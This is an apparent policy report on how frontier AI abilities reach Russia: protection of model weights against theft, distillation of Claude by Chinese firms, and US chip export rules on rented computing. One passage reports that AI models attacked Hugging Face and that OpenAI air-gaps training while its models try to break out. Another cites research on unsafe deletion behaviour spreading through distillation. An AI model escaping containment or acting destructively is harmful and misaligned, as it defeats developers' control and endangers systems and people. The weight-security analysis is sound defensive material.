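Russia's intelligence services belong in the last two rows. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. A developer can't reach a high level of security with one excellent defence, because an attacker who can't break the encryption may bribe an engineer or tamper with a supplier's software.

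Developers have since published some of their defences. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls, of which the most specific to AI is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company doesn't publish the limit, but a sum with an assumed one shows the effect. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. If the limit is 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second:

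8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

An unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer the same file in under 14 minutes. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and three terabytes would take almost four weeks to transfer at the lower rate.

Such a limit is practical because text is tiny compared with model weights. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte holds about 170 million answers. The limit would hardly affect a research computer that sends out only text. It is harder to set on machines that serve millions of customers, where a slow theft could go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic. A thief could also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first, and the nine days help only if the defender notices the unexplained traffic before the transfer ends.

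A limit on the network doesn't stop an employee with a portable drive, so developers also restrict who can access the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve each access request. Only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights, so a stolen login should not work elsewhere. Staff with special privileges must prove their identity again every hour. OpenAI also requires approval from more than one person and keeps detailed logs. In April 2026 it named insiders as a major concern, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

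Limiting the number of copies also matters. Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security, said in her talk *Security* that some developers still had weights on researchers' own computers, though she expected them to confine the files to data centres. Even in data centres, a commercial model is stored in several places. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so its security depends partly on theirs.

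Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and that it strengthened this protection while developing its Astra model. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but a chip has to work with decrypted weights, so they are exposed while the model is running. Some newer chips reduce this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Anthropic's list of ten controls doesn't include this kind of hardware, but the company presents the list as only a selection.

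In November 2026 OpenAI announced a more drastic measure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models on computers cut off from the internet. OpenAI did this to contain the models after some of them attacked Hugging Face in July, and it has its strongest models continually try to break out. The isolation should also make it harder for a human intruder to send weights out during training, but it can't protect a finished model in the same way, because customers need access to it.

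### Resistance to a determined state

Anthropic's February report says these measures should protect the weights against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources, so Anthropic isn't claiming that the measures would stop Russian intelligence. According to ai.rud.is, the August report repeats this and adds that no frontier developer can currently withstand such attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its admission about its own defences is more credible because it doesn't benefit the company commercially.

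Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines much more broadly than the term suggests, as any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count, and so might a technician at a cloud company. Intelligence services have traditionally recruited such people, so this exclusion may matter as much as the one for state hackers.

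Customers and most researchers can check little of this and have to take developers' word for it. Thiergart said that where developers stand on RAND's scale is not public, and Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

Reaching the top level will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those long in advance.

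The temptation to steal weights may grow. Anthropic expects it to as developers check customers more strictly and make it harder to copy a model through its answers. At present a Russian agency can buy a Claude account for a few thousand roubles or download Qwen for free, so it has little need to attempt a difficult theft. If developers close the easier routes, protection will depend more on defences that Anthropic says a determined state could overcome.

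## Copying a model by training on its answers

A company can copy some of Claude's abilities by training its own model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. It doesn't have to steal Claude's weights, which would mean getting a multi-terabyte file out of a guarded data centre. Chinese companies have distilled American models heavily, and several of them publish their own models' weights, which anyone in Russia can download.

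### How a student learns from a teacher

The distiller saves the teacher's answers to prompts such as programming tasks, then trains the student to predict them one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As in any training, the aim is to reduce the student's prediction error, which engineers measure with a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\ldots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

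In this formula, θ is the student's weights and N is the number of saved examples. The i-th prompt is x_i, the teacher's answer to it has T_i tokens, and y_{i,t} is the t-th of them. The term p_θ is the probability the student gives that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer, and log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore improves the student most on tokens to which it had given a low probability.

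Researchers first used "distillation" for a richer method, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90 per cent and "Lyon" 5 per cent, the student learns that "Lyon" is a much better wrong answer than "banana". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that most hosted frontier models return only text, so a distiller who uses one cannot learn from these probabilities.

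Worked reasoning makes up for some of the loss. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months and wants to know his total over nine years. A student could memorise the final answer, 999,000, without learning anything that helps with the next problem. In the worked solution, a year has three four-month periods, so he drives 111,000 miles a year and nine times that in total. Each step gives the student something to predict, and similar steps recur in other problems.

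Developers therefore tend to hide a model's full reasoning or replace it with a summary. It's not clear how much this helps. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, argues in *How distillation is used today* that answers without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. But Allouah and colleagues found that student models recovered a meaningful amount of ability from the summaries that commercial models provide. Their experiments were in mathematics, where a short summary may contain most of the useful steps, while a summary of a long programming session probably leaves out more.

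### The campaigns against American models

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, and gave volumes for five of them. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days in each period, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company and models | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
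| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning, partly from relayed customer requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning from Opus |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Reasoning, and cleaning of training data |
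| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Reworking its own users' coding sessions |

The totals are misleading on their own because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model design.

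The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

These volumes are far above those in Anthropic's February report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged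 copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added. Some of the apparent growth may be due to better detection, which Anthropic was working on throughout.

Other developers describe the same problem. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on its data. According to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* notes that Google has reported similar attempts. These sources give no volume figures from OpenAI or Google comparable to Anthropic's.

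The American government made the same accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that distillation was the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies may have got much of their information from the American developers, which would weaken their account as independent confirmation.

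The advisory also gets its dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model was on sale before August of that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not during the period the advisory gives.

### What the companies and Beijing reply

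Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September findings, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond before publication, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered questions about the June letter when Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

China's Commerce Ministry has said more. Its first statement came after the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that developers in both countries routinely do it, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September it called the agencies' warning groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it, according to *China dismisses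 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

The second half of that argument is largely true. American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the White House described legitimate distillation as vital to open AI development in the same week it accused Moonshot, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, the false identities and the breach of its terms. The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address these. Critics also point out that American developers trained on other people's books and songs without asking, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in one such case. This history is relevant to whether the developers have the right to complain, but not to whether the campaigns happened.

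Anthropic has an interest in the matter. In its June letter, it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese companies and close loopholes in the chip rules. Outsiders can't check its counts, but the campaigns very probably took place on roughly the scale it describes. It gives details of particular campaigns, including the number of accounts, and the responses so far contain no detailed rebuttal of any of them.

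### How much ability passes to the student

The number of exchanges is a measure of a company's effort and doesn't tell us how much the company gained. Controlled experiments can measure the gain, but only on models much smaller than the ones in dispute.

In one experiment, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained students of four sizes to match a teacher's probabilities, the richer method that hosted models don't allow. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 4.3 percentage points on a test of olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on a programming test. The student with 1.7 billion gained about 2.5 on each. The 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing in mathematics and 1.8 points in programming, while the 8-billion-parameter student lost a point in mathematics and gained 0.6 in programming. The larger students still had room to improve, since the 4-billion-parameter model solved only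 48 per cent of the olympiad problems before this training.

A large model may still be able to learn from a teacher. These students were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K3, and they answered self-contained questions, while the Chinese companies mostly wanted Claude to work through long tasks with software tools. But the result does show that a method that helps a weak student may do little for a strong one.

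In the 2025 experiments that needed only 1,000 examples, the students probably learned to use abilities they already had from earlier training, so the results probably don't contradict this, though they seem to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes a frontier model's answers as an efficient way to get a student started on reasoning.

Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It has published no figures for this, so the size of the uplift is unclear.

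Developers can try to make their models' answers less useful for training a student model. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a developer can also send such customers to a weaker model without telling them. Allouah and colleagues tested defences that alter the responses. Against the best existing ones, a student that concentrated on the most useful answers scored roughly 50 per cent higher than one that treated all answers alike. Earlier tests had assumed the less selective student, so they overstated how well the defences worked. The defences also cost money because they slow the teacher model down. On one mathematics test, the strongest made it take 2.9 times as long to answer, and a cheaper alternative 1.6 times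 as long.

### What else explains the Chinese models

Lambert has made the most detailed case against the view that Chinese progress is mostly copying. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), he estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would mean Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3, which he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of such data. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

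The September figures weaken the part of the argument about DeepSeek, which made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July. At Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as in Olmo 3's dataset. Alibaba would not have trained on all of them, and the total depends on a guess about the length of an exchange, but a shortage of data is no longer a good reason to think the effect is small.

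Lambert's other argument, which doesn't depend on the volume of copying, is that the share of a model's ability that comes from copied answers has fallen as reinforcement learning has grown. Developers use reinforcement learning after a model has learned from examples. The model attempts a task many times, and training favours the attempts that succeed. The model being trained has to make these attempts itself, so a developer can't get them from Claude, and producing them takes most of the computing. Lambert still expects copying to help a company enter a field where American models are far ahead. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers have had trouble making use of the strongest ones.

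Chinese developers can also catch up by reading about other laboratories' innovations and replicating them, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats as a separate way for companies with less computing power to keep pace. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which collect their own data from their devices and video services.

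The two sides disagree most sharply about Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Anthropic's own report gives little support to the agencies' claim. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable or the Mythos models is an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but the public evidence suggests that Moonshot is much more likely to have trained K3 on Opus's answers than on Fable's.

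K3's quality neither proves nor rules out copying, because a model trained on another model's answers can outperform it at some tasks. In blind tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building web pages and other front-end code, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But Moonshot conceded a "noticeable gap" to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall user experience, as MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports.

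The agencies have weak grounds for inferring from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, since a company will send millions of requests for a modest gain if requests are cheap. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies months in areas such as agentic coding, where Claude was ahead, and much less in areas where they were already strong. Nobody has published an estimate of how far behind they would be without it.

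### Safeguards stay behind

According to Anthropic, the safeguards that stop people from misusing Claude do not transfer to a student model trained on its answers. In February it had said only that this was likely. The finding is unsurprising, because a student learns to reproduce the answers its maker collected, and a company that collects answers about software has few examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon. Training on answers also would not copy safeguards outside the teacher's weights, such as Fable 5's separate blocking programs.

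Distillation can transfer dangerous abilities that the developer wasn't trying to copy. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with biological or cyber harm even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over to both. Anthropic published no figures for this result either. The developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards. It can also deliberately remove them, a possibility that White House adviser Michael Kratsios raised in a memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

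Undesirable behaviours seem to pass from one model to another more easily than desirable ones. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models with an unsafe tendency to delete things. Students with 8 billion parameters that learned from a teacher of the same size chose deletion in 35.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent without the biased teacher. The rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent between training runs, but the effect also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

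### From an American model to a Russian user

An American model's abilities can reach Russia if a Chinese company collects the model's answers, trains a second model (the "student") on them and publishes the student's weights, and someone in Russia runs it. The evidence for each step differs from one student model to another.

| Step | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company collected an American model's answers | Documented | Documented | Documented |
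| The answers went into a particular model | Asserted by US agencies for R1 and V3 | Asserted by Anthropic for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Asserted by US agencies for K2 and K3 |
| The company published the weights | Documented for R1 and V3 | Documented for many versions, but Alibaba keeps some closed | Documented for K2 and K3 |
| A Russian user ran that model | Inferred: Yandex's cloud customers use DeepSeek, version unknown | Inferred: the known Russian cases involve older versions | Inferred: nothing prevents a download |

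The Qwen column matters most, because Russian ministries name Qwen more than any other foreign model and Yandex built its own models on it. Yandex used Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, which Alibaba released in September 2024 and April 2025, and the Russian hackers' LAMEHUG program used a version of Qwen 2.5. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, and Anthropic connects its findings with Qwen 3.5 and later. The best-known Russian uses of Qwen therefore predate the documented copying. Alibaba may have distilled American models earlier without being caught, but there is no public evidence that Yandex's models contain abilities copied from Claude.

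That will probably change as Russian users move to newer models. If Anthropic is right, an agency that carries out its 2026–2028 plan with a current open version of Qwen would be using a model trained partly on Claude's answers. K3 is less likely to spread through ministries because it is so large. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than a server with eight H200 chips can hold. A Delta Computers machine with all twenty chips would have enough memory.

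A Russian developer can also repeat the process on a Chinese model. With the model's weights, the developer can read its probabilities for every token and use the richer kind of distillation, without needing fake accounts or risking a ban. Each round of copying probably loses something, and none of the experiments above measured how much of a teacher's ability remains after two rounds.

Washington's main worry about distillation is that Chinese companies will pass American models' abilities to China's armed forces, and Just Security argues for government action on the same grounds. Those abilities would reach Russia through a further transfer from China. American developers cannot see that transfer, because the last link they can observe is a fake account that appears to be in Singapore or Japan. The only user known to connect the campaigns directly with the Russian state is the IT operator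 whose defence-related data DeepSeek relayed to Claude. That case ran in the opposite direction, because the operator supplied data to DeepSeek, which may have kept the exchange to train on.

Russia also gains less from distillation than from Chinese models as a whole. If Alibaba had never sent Claude a request, Russian agencies could still download Qwen, but it would be somewhat worse at the tasks for which Alibaba trained it on Claude's answers, or would reach the same level some months later. Most agencies would hardly notice the difference when sorting citizens' letters and summarising regulations. A team writing software for drones might notice it, because coding is among the abilities that the Chinese companies worked hardest to copy.

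## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Running a downloaded model takes chips, and training a new one takes far more. American companies design most of the best chips. Since 2022, American policy has been to refuse licences to sell them to Russia, with few exceptions, and the United States has also restricted sales to China. For most of that time, though, a company from either country could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits such rentals.

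### How the rules sort chips and buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length roughly offsets the difference. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the doubled speeds that Nvidia often advertises, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

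Since October 2023 a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has belonged to the most tightly controlled class. A buyer could get round a limit on TPP alone by using many small chips, so BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the top class if its density is at least 5.92. A second class covers less powerful data-centre chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

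The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, far above every limit. After these limits came in, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, so it narrowly misses both sets of criteria for the second class.

Whether a chip above the limits needs a licence depends partly on where it is going. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS also considers where the buyer is based. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it presumes that it will refuse a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes Russia and China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by having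 the chips delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore. An exporter may also need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the chips, such as building a supercomputer in China, or because the buyer is on the Entity List, which names companies and organisations that the government considers a risk.

The performance limits hardly matter for Russia. According to eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, any item on the Commerce Control List needs a licence for either country, and the policy is to deny it. A shop may send a modest graphics card to an ordinary customer in Shanghai without a licence, but it needs one to send the same card to Moscow. BIS considers some applications case by case, such as those for flight safety, medical needs or the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies.

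### American rules for chips made abroad

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100 chip, and another company may build it into a server in Taiwan or Mexico. A dealer in Dubai can then sell the server, which may never have entered the United States. American law still applies under the foreign direct product rules, which cover foreign goods made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant built with it. Almost all advanced chips meet this test because their designers use American software and their factories use American machines.

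According to National Law Review (2026), a controlled foreign-made chip also remains subject to American export rules inside a foreign-made board or server. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by building the chip into a larger product.

In *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), BIS forecast 350 more licence applications a year from the new requirements for items already subject to American rules, and 2,000 more from the new direct product rule for Russia. These figures are only a rough guide to how much trade the rules cover, because companies rarely apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse, but they suggest that BIS expected much of the affected trade to be in foreign-made goods.

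American officials have no power to search a warehouse in Dubai, even if US export rules cover the chips inside. They have to rely on the local government's help or on a dealer's fear of losing access to American goods.

### The controls on Russia and Europe's part in them

The controls on Russia took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion. They covered seven of the Commerce Control List's ten categories, including electronics and computers. BIS extended them to the whole list on 8 April. For military buyers, the controls covered almost everything except food and medicine, including goods too ordinary to be on the list. BIS also moved 45 Russian organisations to the Entity List and applied this wider ban to them.

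The American direct product rules for Russia generally don't apply to shipments from countries that promised substantially similar controls of their own. The first countries exempted were the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. If a company in Germany wants to send German-made electronics to Russia, the German authorities are mainly responsible for stopping it.

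EU sanctions ban selling Russia dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) and other advanced technology, including many ordinary microchips. EU law binds European companies and people doing business in Europe. It has no equivalent of the American direct product rule, so it doesn't cover the resale of chips between foreign dealers. The EU tries to compensate by listing companies, some of them in China, Turkey and the Gulf, to which Europeans may not sell such goods. It adds names in rounds, including one in October 2026. Since March 2024 it has also required exporters of the most sensitive goods to prohibit resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. Both measures depend on European exporters knowing their customers, and a dealer can register a new company faster than the EU can agree on a new list.

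### The changing rules for China

The controls on China began in October 2022 and were narrower. They covered the most powerful chips and the machines for making advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower connections. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS had overestimated the importance of connection speed and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

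A year later BIS dropped the connection test, added the performance density and headquarters tests, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. Companies had complained that the first version was too complex and had taken effect without enough consultation. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. This is a reasonable argument for acting without warning, but it doesn't explain why BIS missed a gap that Nvidia soon found.

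The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of some closed models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

That decision left companies unsure which parts of the older controls still applied, because the rule had also rewritten or confirmed some of them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the announcement left an opening for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy advanced chips. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for these subsidiaries. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using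 the chips they already had, and nobody has established how many had been shipped.

US policy on chip sales to China itself changed several times in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

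The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau now considers export license applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. A seller's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

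Nothing changed for sales to Russia, but BIS considered that Russians might use the chips remotely. An applicant must list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, one of eight places, including Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. A data centre in China can rent its H200s to a customer in Moscow as easily as to one in Shanghai, and the American government has few ways to check who is using the chips after the sale.

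### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Companies began renting computing power to get around the controls early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese company on the Entity List, rented access to A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for companies that can't import the chips. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), companies from China and other restricted countries have rented capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

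BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including Russia and Belarus.

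Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A restricted company can therefore rent up to 758 H100s before the data centre's supplier needs a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounded figure of about 750. The table, which uses the manufacturers' published speeds, shows that the limit is lower for stronger chips.

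| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 trillion | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 334 |

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

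The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. This puts pressure on data centres that have never dealt with the American government, because a supplier that fears a penalty will refuse to sell to a data centre that withholds information.

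The licence requirement continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Kazakhstan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Russian company. BIS treats this change as a new transfer, so the data centre needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

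Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out must get a licence to continue serving them within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case but has not published the factors it will weigh. It's unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for an answer at the deadline.

BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement. A system that generates any new text, images or software doesn't qualify. Katten points out that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exception, because it gives operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

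### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk that someone will pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer higher than normal in these countries. The requirement covers shipments of any size, including those too small for the 12-million limit. When deciding on an application, BIS considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American investigators.

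Customers that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received which chips. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, because American authorities can question and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

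BIS threatens governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licences for more chips or downgrade its status under the export rules. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the initial list of five. This power may matter more in the long run than the list itself, because dealers often moved their business elsewhere after earlier controls.

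The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most advanced chips need a licence to go there, but BIS presumes it will grant one, and certain approved companies need none. The 12-million limit still applies to data centres in the Emirates.

### What the rule leaves open to Russian users

The limit makes it much harder to rent enough chips to train a frontier model, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands, but a company can still train a useful model within it. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A company with 758 H100s gets about 18,200 chip-hours a day, so a run of that size would take roughly five months. This estimate excludes the experiments that come first, and V3 is now an old model.

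The limit is far too high to affect a customer who only wants to run a model. A server with eight H200s can run a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, and has a TPP of about 127,000, or 1 per cent of the limit. A Russian agency could rent 94 such servers and stay below it. The office work that Russian ministries plan to give language models would need much less computing power. Treasury sanctions may forbid an American company from providing some of these services, but a foreign data centre with no American owner or staff is less exposed to them.

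A customer can also divide a large order among several unconnected data centres, each below the limit, because BIS adds their capacity together only if they are linked. This is awkward for training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, but easy for running finished models, where each server can handle requests by itself.

It isn't clear whose use counts towards the 12 million. Katten describes a limit for each company and advises data centres to keep a running total for every group of related customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a single total for all restricted companies using a data centre. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be within the limit on the first reading but would together exceed it on the second.

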